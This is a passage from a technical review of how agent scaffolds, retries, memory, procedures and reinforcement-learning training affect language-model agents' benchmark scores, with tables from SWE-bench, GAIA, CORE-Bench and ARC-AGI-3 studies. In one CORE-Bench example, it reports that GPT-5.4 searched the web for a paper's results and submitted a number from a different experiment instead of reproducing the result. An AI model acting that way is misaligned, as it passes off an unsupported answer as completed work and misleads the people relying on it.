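With unlimited attempts, the share of tasks with a correct submission rises from 56% to 72%, and the share with a wrong one rises from 11% to 28%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong submission does. If it does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt is already a net loss, even without counting the computation it uses.

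Stroebl and colleagues tested the same idea on actual samples from four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. They gave one point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. With higher penalties, it was sometimes zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all. With low penalties, the best number varied a lot between model families, and the researchers couldn't identify why.

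### Simple retries against complex agents

If retrying with a check is this powerful on short programs, an elaborate scaffold has to beat it to prove that its other parts matter. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made that comparison on HumanEval. They reran three published agents: Reflexion, whose notes on failed attempts came up earlier, LDB, which debugs failing programs, and LATS, which searches through alternative solutions. All three used example tests that came with each problem. The simple baselines used the same tests but made no attempt to understand a failure:

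- **Retry** called the model again, up to five times, until a program passed.
- **Warming** did the same but raised the temperature (the randomness of the model's output) from 0 to 0.5 along the way.
- **Escalation** began with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

The best complex agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much.

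This result is mixed evidence for the recovery claim. The baselines still detected errors, since a failed test triggered each new attempt, so detection may well have been valuable. The diagnosis and repair that followed added no measurable benefit. Kapoor and colleagues caution that these techniques might still help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. HumanEval programs are only a few lines long, so starting again discards very little work, whereas starting again on a 200-step task discards a great deal.

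### Restarting from the middle of an earlier attempt

SWE-Replay tries to avoid some of that waste. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *SWE-Replay*, keep a store of the agent's earlier runs on an issue and let later attempts branch off from them. The first attempt starts from scratch. Each later one has a 50% chance of starting from scratch and a 50% chance of resuming a stored run, in which case the scaffold chooses the starting point as follows:

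1. It discards runs whose final patch broke the project's existing tests.
2. It groups the remaining steps by which files the agent had looked at before each step, and picks a group at random, with better odds for groups that contain few steps.
3. Within the group, it picks a step at random, with better odds for steps where the agent wrote more paragraphs of reasoning, on the theory that these were important decisions.

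The scaffold then restores the files to their state before that step, and the agent continues from there with a new step. After ten attempts, the scaffold drops patches that break existing tests and chooses among the rest by majority vote. The scaffold never looks for where a run went wrong, so this is a more efficient form of retrying rather than error correction.

Ding and Zhang tested the parts of the method on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified, using the open model Devstral-Small-2 in Live-SWE-agent.

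| Setup, ten attempts each | Resolve rate | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts from scratch | 52% | $1.73 |
| Resuming from random steps | 56% | $1.78 |
| Also discarding runs that broke tests | 56% | $1.53 |
| Also favouring rarely explored sets of files | 58% | $1.55 |
| Also favouring steps with more reasoning | 60% | $1.52 |

The full method solved four more issues than ten fresh attempts. Each of the last two selection rules added only one solved issue, which is too little to show that either rule works. Having the model rate the quality of every step instead gave 54% and doubled the cost.

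The same model and scaffold resolved 65.0% of all 500 issues, up from 63.2%. Across five combinations of model and scaffold, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 points, while the savings were more consistent, at 11% to 17%. The paper's headline improvement of 3.8% is relative, from 58.0% to 60.2%. The resolve rate barely changed on SWE-bench Pro. The one large gain, from 31% to 38%, was on a benchmark in nine programming languages.

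Ding and Zhang measure only the resolve rate and the cost, so their results can't show whether replay improves coverage or selection. In a simplified calculation of why the method works, they assume that branching from a correct run always gives another correct run, and they ignore the chance of reaching a fix from a failed one. Under those assumptions, replay never solves an issue for the first time and only adds copies of a correct patch, which makes that patch more likely to win the vote. Coverage would fall, because about half of the later attempts could not produce a first success. Real runs don't always fit these assumptions. In one example, fresh attempts kept editing the file that the issue mentioned, while a resumed run went on to another file and fixed the bug there.

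Ten attempts may also do little better than one when a strong model has only a weak way to choose among them. With Gemini 3 Pro in mini-SWE-agent, ten fresh attempts resolved 75.4% of SWE-bench Verified. In the study of agent-written tests described earlier, a single run of the same model and scaffold resolved 74.2%. The settings differed, so the comparison is rough.

### Different scaffolds or just more attempts

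Attempts can also differ because they come from different scaffolds. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) compared five leading open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. The best agent solved 147 issues, and the other four solved between 102 and 119 each. All five agents solved 52 of the issues, and 184 were solved by at least one agent. The paper describes the 37 issues that the best agent missed but another agent solved as ones a better scaffold could solve, since the same model had solved them in a different scaffold.

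They don't compare the five scaffolds' combined total with five runs of the best agent, which would also have solved more issues than one run. In the experiments with and without code execution, about 9% of tasks changed outcome between two runs of the same agent. A similar rate here would mean about 27 changes among 300 issues. If the changes all came from issues the agent solves half the time, there would have to be 54 such issues, plus 120 that it always solves, to give an average of 147. Five runs would then solve about 172 different issues, 25 more than one run, compared with the 37 gained by combining scaffolds. If the changes came instead from issues it solves one time in five, the same reasoning gives about 187 issues after five runs, more than the five scaffolds solved together.

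Both figures use a rate of change taken from other models, so they show only that chance could explain most or all of the 37. The DeepSeek results also support this possibility, since five attempts in one scaffold raised coverage by almost 14 points, slightly more than the 12-point difference between 147 and 184. However, DeepSeek started much lower and had more room to improve. Measuring what variety adds would require running each of the five agents five times and comparing the issues covered by five runs of one agent with those covered by one run of each.

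Even if different scaffolds do resolve different issues, a system that ran all five agents might not resolve all 184. Hao and colleagues used the official grader to count the issues that at least one agent resolved, whereas such a system would have to choose among the agents' patches itself.

### When a retry score is a fair measure

A score based on several attempts fairly measures what an agent can do if the real setting offers the same chances as the experiment. The real setting has to give feedback that distinguishes right attempts from wrong ones, and it has to allow several submissions or at least let the agent test its attempts before submitting one. Failed attempts also have to use few resources and do no harm.

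Formal proof meets all three conditions. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, rejected attempts do no harm, and one success is enough. Coverage is therefore the right score, and the success rate of a single attempt understates what the system can do. An attacker who can see immediately whether a break-in has worked, and who risks little by failing, is in much the same position. This matters when evaluators want to know what a model could do if misused.

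Ordinary software repair meets the conditions only in part. Failed patches are harmless as long as they stay in a test environment, but the hidden tests that identify the correct one don't exist outside the benchmark. The lack of these tests also affects cost comparisons. Five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct cost about a fifth as much as one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered more of SWE-bench Lite (29.6% against 26.7%). But someone still had to find the correct patch among DeepSeek's five, while Claude's single patch was ready to submit. Coverage is of little use for an agent that sends emails or places orders, because the failed attempts have already had their effects.

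Even with perfect feedback, luck can inflate the score. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, solved 0.27% of the competition maths problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Many of these problems have short numerical answers, and only the final answer counted, so a good part of that 57% was probably guesswork. Counting those guesses as elicitation headroom would overstate the model's mathematical ability.

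## Information, memory and procedures as rival explanations

The usual explanation of scaffold gains is that scaffolds let a model correct its mistakes but add little knowledge. Researchers can test the claim about knowledge by keeping the model fixed, changing the scaffold and looking at what the better scaffold supplied.

METR ran an early experiment of this kind in March 2024, using 195 tasks that included coding exercises, server repairs and general questions. It first compared versions of GPT-4 in a simple scaffold with only a command line and Python. The raw model, trained only to predict text, completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, completed 30%. METR then gave that release a better scaffold, with added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. The model also proposed eight actions at each step, and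 a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. The score rose from 30% to 38%, each with a margin of error of 6 points, but the gain wasn't statistically significant.

The 8-point difference reflects both picking the best of eight actions, which should prevent some mistakes, and browsing, which supplies information, so it can't separate the two explanations. The comparison also probably overstates what training added, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, both more elaborate open-source scaffolds of the time, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model.

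### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Newer models can gain much more from a change of scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. In ReAct, a single agent alternates between reasoning and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner divides the task, an actor carries out the parts, and a rater reviews progress and can ask for a revision. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

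On the harder level 2 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. This 28-point gap excludes attempts that crashed because of a fault in the provider's software, and it falls to 14 points if crashes count as wrong answers. The true gap is uncertain because the fault occurred when agents fetched web pages, so excluding those attempts may have removed some of the harder questions. The gaps for other models were less sensitive to how crashes were counted. With crashes counted as wrong, the gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

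Starace also measured how often an attempt with a tool error still ended in a correct answer. At level 2, the average across models was 0.38 with ReAct, 0.57 with Planner-Actor-Rater and 0.51 with planner-then-executor. These differences fit the recovery claim but don't establish it, because the measure is accuracy on the attempts that contained an error. A scaffold that is more accurate for some other reason, such as better search results, will also score higher. The scaffolds also gave agents different numbers of chances to err, since ReAct made 22.0 tool calls per attempt and planner-then-executor made 6.4. Starace treats the rates as descriptive and makes no claim about their cause.

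The comparison with ReAct has another weakness, because the ReAct agent had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. The gap may therefore come partly from better access to information. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, so comparing them gives a better idea of what a built-in reviewer adds.

The rater doesn't seem to have helped the strong models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 75.2% of level 2 questions right with Planner-Actor-Rater and 86.0% with planner-then-executor, which has no rater. For Opus, the two scaffolds have almost the same advantage over ReAct in Starace's statistical model. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, got only 22.6% of the easier level 1 questions right with planner-then-executor, about 23 points below its best scaffold, so it did need something that planner-then-executor lacked. That may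 have been the rater, but Planner-Actor-Rater also gives the model one subtask at a time.

### Repairs and rewrites on CORE-Bench

In each of CORE-Bench v1.1's 39 tasks, an agent must reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex CLI but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent, the best result in the study, so whatever held GPT-5.4 back in that scaffold did not stop Opus.

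Scaffolds with equal scores can also differ in which tasks get solved. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the tasks in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but in each scaffold it solved six tasks that it missed in the other. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. Chance may explain much of this difference, as with the five scaffolds on SWE-bench Lite. If every task had an 82.1% chance of success in either scaffold, two runs would disagree on 11 or 12 of the 39 tasks on average. Some tasks are surely harder than others, which would make chance disagreements rarer. Repeated runs in the same scaffold would show how much rarer, but the researchers repeated runs only in Codex CLI.

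They also used a language model to sort the recorded runs by how the agent dealt with problems in the paper's code. Agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they found the cause of a failure and fixed it directly (269 cases), and 67.8% of the time when they gave up on the original code and wrote their own version (59 cases). This difference may overstate the benefit of diagnosis and repair, because agents often turn to rewriting when a direct fix fails. In Claude Code, for example, Opus 4.5 couldn't install a package that one paper's code needed, so it wrote its own version of the analysis, prepared the data differently and got a wrong answer. That run would count as a failure of rewriting, even though a failed repair came first.

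On the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches, direct fixes succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%, so task difficulty doesn't explain the difference. But rewrites may have come mostly from weaker combinations of model and scaffold, or from runs that hit worse obstacles. Codex CLI used direct fixes 82% of the time, compared with 49% for CORE-Agent.

The scaffold itself caused some of the obstacles. In one CORE-Agent run, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 met a similar fault in CORE-Agent, recreated the links and solved the task. In Codex CLI and OpenCode, GPT-5.4 had the data and only had to fix a crash caused by an overly long folder path. A better scaffold can therefore raise the score by causing fewer errors, without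 making the agent better at correcting them.

Of the 56 failures Nadgir and colleagues classified, 18 came from a wrong measure or calculation, 14 of them in CORE-Agent. Such a mistake often produces a plausible number and no error message, so the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. In another 14 of the 56, the agent kept trying fixes that didn't work until time ran out. Those agents had already noticed a problem, so more error detection would not have helped.

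### Missing requirements on SWE-bench Pro

Checking can't make up for information the agent can't get. On SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues normally give agents a description of the problem, a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions and classes the hidden tests use. When they gave only the description, GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%.

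However, much of the missing information was about what the grader expects. One task is to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, use Google Books as a data source. The description already says that the program should return no result if Google finds several matches. The requirements add that a function must be named `stage_from_google_books` and placed in a particular file. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject working features over such details, a problem that SWE-bench Verified shares.

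This result shows that information can determine whether an agent passes, but not that it explains the gains from scaffolds. A scaffold could supply these requirements only by asking the person who wrote them. The retrieval guardrail in EviACT is a closer test of what a scaffold can supply, and it added only 2 points.

### Memory of earlier trials

*Battery-Sim-Agent* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compares information and memory within one scaffold. Engineers simulate batteries with models that depend on quantities they can't easily measure, such as how porous an electrode is, so they adjust these quantities until the simulated voltage and capacity match those of a real battery. *Battery-Sim-Agent* gives this job to a language model. In each round, the agent proposes new values, the scaffold runs the simulation, and the agent receives a report on how the result differs from the target.

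The researchers removed one part of the scaffold at a time, using Qwen2.5-32B on eight cases with 15 rounds each.

| Setup | Average error after 15 rounds |
|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 3.33% |
| No expert knowledge about batteries | 5.44% |
| One overall error score instead of a detailed report | 6.64% |
| No memory of earlier rounds | 32.94% |

Removing memory raised the average error from 3.33% to 32.94%, far more than removing either the expert knowledge or the detailed report. The size of the effect is uncertain because the average covers only eight cases, and a single case with an error of about 240% would be enough to produce the whole increase. Errors also varied a lot between cases in the paper's main experiments.

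The memory was mostly a record of mistakes. For each round, it stored what the agent had tried, why, and how far the result was from the target. Without this record, the agent can still detect that its latest values are wrong, but it can't determine whether its last change made the match better or worse. The ablation therefore removed much of the agent's ability to correct errors, even though the simulator still reported them.

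Memory made an even more visible difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it grows too long (compaction). The scores and costs below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

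| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The only difference ARC Prize describes between the harnesses is how they manage the model's context. Neither adds a reviewer or facts about the games. Extra computation can't explain the gain either, because the runs with better memory were cheaper. On games that the model solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

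OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happens without this memory. OpenAI's engineers investigated why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored low in the official harness. The harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves but not the plans and insights behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. The model kept working out the same game from the beginning. When the engineers retained its reasoning and enabled compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

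OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. The Standard harness removes that reasoning, so the gap may be smaller for models that other companies trained differently. OpenAI also does not report a separate score for each of the two settings, so it is unclear which one mattered more.

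The gap is large enough to distort comparisons between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used scores from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The newer model therefore accounts for about 55 points of the difference, and the change of harness for the other 37.

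These results partly support the idea that scaffolds add little knowledge. The harness gave Astra no information about the games. Its contribution was to keep available what the model had learned by playing, such as which control rotated which object. Some of that knowledge came from failed moves.

### Procedures that the agent could have followed itself

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested the effect of procedures by changing a single instruction. The agent runs on Codex, and a small script tells it to continue whenever it stops before the task is over. The baseline prompt tells the agent to keep working until it has finished, while the Stop-and-report prompt tells it to stop and report any problem or doubt. No person reads the report. The script only reminds the agent of its goal and suggests rereading the task description if necessary.

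Rodionov tried both versions with two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at two reasoning settings each. Stop-and-report raised the average score on ARC-AGI-3 in all four combinations, by 1.4 to 7.3 points. On AGI Maze, a set of text-based labyrinths, it raised seven of eight scores, by up to 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. Each score averages only two or three runs of the full task set, so the smaller differences may be noise.

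The new instruction contained no facts about any game, but it directed the agent to notice trouble and reconsider, which is a form of error detection. The gains may therefore support the recovery claim as much as the procedures explanation. They may also come from extra computation, since Stop-and-report cost 2% to 52% more on ARC-AGI-3.

The task description says that the agent should reset the level after losing a game and avoid resetting at other times. Rodionov's second change was to have the script do this reset and to tell the agent not to reset the game itself. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its second-highest reasoning setting, the score rose from 77.3% to 84.6% and the cost rose by 11%. With GPT-5.5 at its lower setting, the score rose from 34.9% to 45.9%, but the cost tripled. Part of that increase may be because an agent that gets further in a game has more levels to play.

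A specialised ARC-AGI-3 agent did better still. Its scaffold sorts the agent's observations by level and attempt, and requires the agent to keep a written account of how the game works. The scaffold adds no rules or solutions, and the general agent had the files and tools to do the same itself. The scripted reset alone closed 34% to 60% of the gap between Stop-and-report and this specialised agent. Models evidently don't always follow a useful procedure, even when they have everything they need to do so.

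More experience didn't always help. In another AGI Maze test, the agent first played seven tutorial labyrinths with open maps. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's score on the next labyrinth in every comparison, in one case from 66.7% to 58.2%. They helped GPT-5.6 Sol at one reasoning setting and had mixed effects at the other.

OpenAI and Rodionov both tested GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, so six setups can be roughly compared.

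| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| With retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Rodionov's baseline agent in Codex | 89.6% |
| With Stop-and-report | 91.0% |
| With scripted resets as well | 93.3% |
| Specialised ARC-AGI-3 agent | 97.9% |

By far the largest step, from 38.3% to 89.6%, is between two studies that may differ in other ways, such as how many moves they allowed. But the Codex agent also had the important advantages of being able to save files, write and run programs, and look at the game as a picture. Files are a form of memory and pictures a form of information. Programs let the agent plan its moves by calculation, but they can also catch errors. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote a program for one maze game that compared its predictions with what happened. The 51-point difference can't be attributed to any one of these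 explanations.

### Why memory and error correction overlap

Checking and memory overlap because an agent can avoid repeating a mistake only if it remembers it. Suppose a bug has ten plausible fixes, only one of which works, and the agent may try up to ten times. A reliable check shows whether each attempt worked.

| What the agent has | Chance of finding the fix |
|---|---|
| Neither a check nor memory | 10% |
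| Memory but no check | 10% |
| A check but no memory, choosing at random each time | 65% |
| A check and memory | 100% |

Without a check, the agent has no reason to abandon its first choice and nothing useful to store in memory. With a check but no memory, it wastes attempts on fixes that have already failed. The chance of success could be even lower than 65%, because a language model given the same input tends to produce similar answers. If it chose the same fix every time, the check would add nothing and the chance would stay at 10%.

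The full system in this example gains 90 points over an agent with neither the check nor the memory. Removing the check loses all 90 points, and removing the memory loses 35. By the measure from the first section, the check accounts for 100% of the gain and the memory for 39%. If the agent always repeated its first choice without memory, each part would account for 100%. A researcher who removed only the memory would then see the whole gain disappear and might conclude that error correction had contributed nothing. Readers could misread the large loss in *Battery-Sim-Agent* in the same way.

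Procedures overlap with error correction in a similar way. An instruction to reread the task after a failure does not help an agent that never notices the failure, and noticing it may help little if the agent then continues as before. Information also overlaps with error correction, because reading a requirement can prevent an error or reveal one the agent has already made.

Memory can also hinder error correction. In the running-total experiments, models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the context. A scaffold that keeps every failed attempt in full may therefore help the agent avoid one error while making others more likely. A short note that a fix failed, and why, might give most of the benefit with less harm. Compaction may work partly for this reason, but neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI tested this explanation.

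To measure the overlap, researchers would have to run all four combinations in the table above, with the same model and a fixed limit on computation. None of the studies in this section did so. Chen and colleagues removed one part at a time, and Rodionov added one change on top of another. The experiment would be fairly simple in a coding scaffold, which could show or hide test results and separately keep or delete the record of earlier attempts. If test results helped only when the agent also kept that record, the gain would come from the combination and could not be divided between the two parts.

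## Recovery that training has built into models

Models can learn through training to check their work and backtrack without help from the scaffold. A scaffold component that used to supply these behaviors may then add little.

### How rewards can teach recovery

In reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, the model attempts each task several times, a program grades the final results, and the training algorithm makes the choices in successful attempts more likely.

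Reinforcement learning can reward recovery, as in the number puzzle Countdown. Suppose a model must combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32. In one attempt, it tries (30 − 25) × 4 + 3, gets 23, notes that this is too low, and then tries (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, which is 32. In another attempt, it submits 23. Only the first attempt earns the reward, so the model becomes a little more likely to compare its result with the target and try again.

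An attempt that gets the right answer immediately earns the same reward as one that corrects a mistake first, so training can raise the final score without teaching the model to repair its errors. Suppose a model gets 50% of tasks right the first time and repairs 20% of its wrong answers, for a final score of 60%. Doubling the repair rate to 40% would raise the score to 70%, but so would raising first-attempt accuracy to 62.5%. Researchers have to measure accuracy before and after revision to tell which of the two improved.

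### SCoRe and RLEF

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave models two attempts at each problem. Between attempts, they prompted the model to look for an error without telling it whether there was one. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer improved both attempts but did not increase the gain from the first to the second, because the model learned to give a good first answer and then change little.

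The SCoRe method has two training stages. The first stage rewards the model for a correct second answer and penalizes it if its first answer strays from the original model's, so the model has to improve by revising. The second stage rewards both answers for being correct, with a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and an equal penalty for the reverse.

| Model and benchmark | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
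|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, before | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, after | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, before | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, after | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

The last two columns give shares of all problems. On MATH, accuracy on the second attempt rose by 23 points. Of these, 7.4 came from better first answers, 14.4 from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers, so the model had mainly learned to leave correct work alone. On HumanEval, the share of wrong answers fixed nearly doubled while first attempts got slightly worse, which is much better evidence that the model learned to fix its mistakes.

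A version of the model trained only to give single answers reached 61.8% on MATH with one attempt, 2.6 points below SCoRe's result after two. Most of SCoRe's improvement over the original model's 52.6% therefore didn't require self-correction. Revision still helped for the same number of answers, though. With 32 per problem, majority voting gained 10.5 points when half were revisions and 7.4 when all were independent.

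SCoRe gives the model no outside feedback, but *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama models to use test results. The model writes a program for a competition problem, sees its public test results, and gets up to three attempts. The reward depends on whether the last program also passes private tests. The table compares this loop with three independent attempts on the benchmark CodeContests.

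| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 11.8% | 10.5% | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 9.7% | 16.0% | +6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before | 26.2% | 27.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after | 30.3% | 40.1% | +9.8 |
| GPT-4o, no RLEF training | 25.3% | 24.3% | −1.0 |

Before training, the Llama models often resubmitted the same program despite feedback pointing out its errors. After training, they made larger changes and repaired more programs. When the researchers substituted test output from an unrelated program, repairs became much less reliable, so the trained models were using the content of the feedback. But the chance that at least one of ten programs was correct fell only slightly, which suggests that part of the gain came from trying more varied programs.

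The larger model's repair skill transferred poorly to simpler problems. On HumanEval+, it improved by 5.4 points both with and without feedback, so feedback helped it no more than before. The smaller model did benefit more from feedback on both other benchmarks.

Gehring and colleagues propose replacing complex scaffolding with this kind of training. Their 70B model solved 40.1% of the problems with at most three programs per problem. AlphaCodium, a scaffold in which GPT-4 plans, writes tests and repairs its code, solved 29% even though it could submit five programs chosen from 100. However, the trained model had an advantage because it had been trained on more than 12,000 problems from the same collection.

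### Habits that a model has before training

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that sometimes appears in the model's attempts. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) suggest that this explains why some models gain much more from it than others. They gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did.

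Two models can differ in many ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. The researchers therefore trained Llama briefly, before reinforcement learning, on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that demonstrated backtracking, in some sets together with checking or other strategies. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when the example solutions were all wrong but used the same strategies. With examples that contained no reasoning, or only filler of the same length, it stayed at about 30% to 35%.

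These controls show that neither correct answers nor longer output explains the improvement. The examples could still have taught Llama a search method specific to Countdown, so the researchers also trained it on general mathematical text rich in the same habits. Llama again matched Qwen, while text with few of these habits helped little. But the researchers measured the results only on Countdown, where checking an answer means comparing two numbers. The habits may help less in domains where checking is hard.

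Later in training, Qwen also stopped writing remarks such as "too high" and instead tried one expression after another until it found the right one. Counting written checks could therefore mislead researchers, because the count would have fallen even though the model was still rejecting wrong answers.

### Repeated failed actions in METR's runs

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from METR, looked for a change in recovery between generations of models. It sorted 31 failed runs by GPT-4 1106 and 32 by the newer o1 according to the main type of failure. Repeating a failed action was the main failure in 12 of the GPT-4 runs but only 2 of the o1 runs. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small sample.

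But the two models ran in different scaffolds. GPT-4's scaffold had it propose one command at a time. o1 seemed to struggle with tools and with responding to feedback, so METR gave it a scaffold that had it propose six actions at each step, three of them without regard to its plan, and then score them all. This variety could break a loop even if the model had not improved. METR also saw better recovery in models from GPT-4o onwards, and GPT-4o used the same scaffold as GPT-4, which supports the idea that models improved, although METR gives no counts.

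Another kind of failure, premature abandonment, rose from 8 runs to 16. This category includes submitting work without checking it. The researchers note that o1's failures came from harder tasks, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that o1 checked its work less.

### How current agents check their work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurements of agents' own checks. The study tested ten agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each run, language models identified when the agent first had a complete solution and what its later checks concluded. The researchers then recreated the machine's state at that point and ran the official grader on it.

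Agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions. They detected 61% of the wrong ones and repaired 49% of those they detected. When a check found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. All the agents ran in one scaffold, Terminus-2, which may have encouraged checking, so models may check less often unprompted.

Through their own checks and edits, the agents raised accuracy by an average of 25.4 points between their first complete solution and their final one. Most scaffold ablations show a much smaller gain from a single check. Some of the 25.4 points may not reflect recovery, since an agent may write a rough draft first and improve it later as planned.

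Other studies suggest that models differ in how consistently they check their work and often choose poor checks. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet ran its finished program in every trial and Gemini Flash never did. In *Building to the Test* (2026), an agent building an interactive software library without a supplied checker ran only unit tests, which could not test the interactive features, and never tried the library in a browser. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) lists verification among five recurring weaknesses of agents on long desktop tasks.

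Added checks can still raise the scores of 2026 models. EviACT's enforced guardrails and ExecCritic's separately written tests both did, but telling GPT-5.2 to write more tests made no difference. These studies differ too much for a firm conclusion, but they fit the idea that an added check helps when it provides something the model's own checks lack.

More training can also improve recovery. Luo and colleagues let small Qwen models work until they had a complete solution, then had a stronger model check and repair it. Training on the successful continuations raised the Qwen models' scores by an average of 12.7 points, of which 5.5 came from better first solutions and 7.2 from improvements made after the first solution. ExecCritic's trained repair agent, by contrast, gained more from better first patches than from feedback. Luo and colleagues also found that training on complete runs by the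 stronger model helped less, probably because its mistakes differ from those the small models make. SCoRe had reported the same problem earlier, when a model trained on a fixed set of old mistakes got better at correcting those but worse at correcting its own.

### Why a small ablation effect is ambiguous

If a newer model caught many of the mistakes that a scaffold's reviewer used to catch, removing the reviewer would hardly change the score, even though recovery would matter as much as before. Strong models' high scores in minimal scaffolds could mean that they correct their own mistakes or that they make fewer to begin with.

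Training can also make a component more useful. Asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to review its answer lowered its MATH score by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Test feedback also became more useful to the larger Llama model after training. A component's effect can also differ between models of the same period. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark on replicating AI research, tested a scaffold that stopped agents from ending early and told them to work piece by piece. The scaffold raised the scores of o1 and o3-mini but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

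The small effect of banning code execution is harder to explain by recovery having moved into the model, because the ban also stopped agents from running their own tests. Only reasoning could have replaced those tests, as may have happened with Codex. When a model finds and fixes a mistake while reasoning, the recorded run contains no failed action, so researchers who count visible repairs would miss the fix.

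Researchers could test whether the model has taken over a check's function by switching the scaffold's check and the model's own recovery on and off separately. With the model's recovery off, the scaffold would end the run at the first complete solution, unless the scaffold's check was on and failed, in which case the agent could reopen its work. The hypothetical scores below show the results expected under each explanation.

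| Model's own recovery | Scaffold's check | If the model has taken over the check's function | If recovery matters little |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 60% | 60% |
| On | Off | 58% | 58% |
| Off | On | 55% | 59% |
| Off | Off | 40% | 57% |

An ordinary ablation compares only the top two rows, which show a 2-point loss under either explanation. The bottom two rows distinguish the explanations, because there the check adds 15 points under one and 2 under the other.

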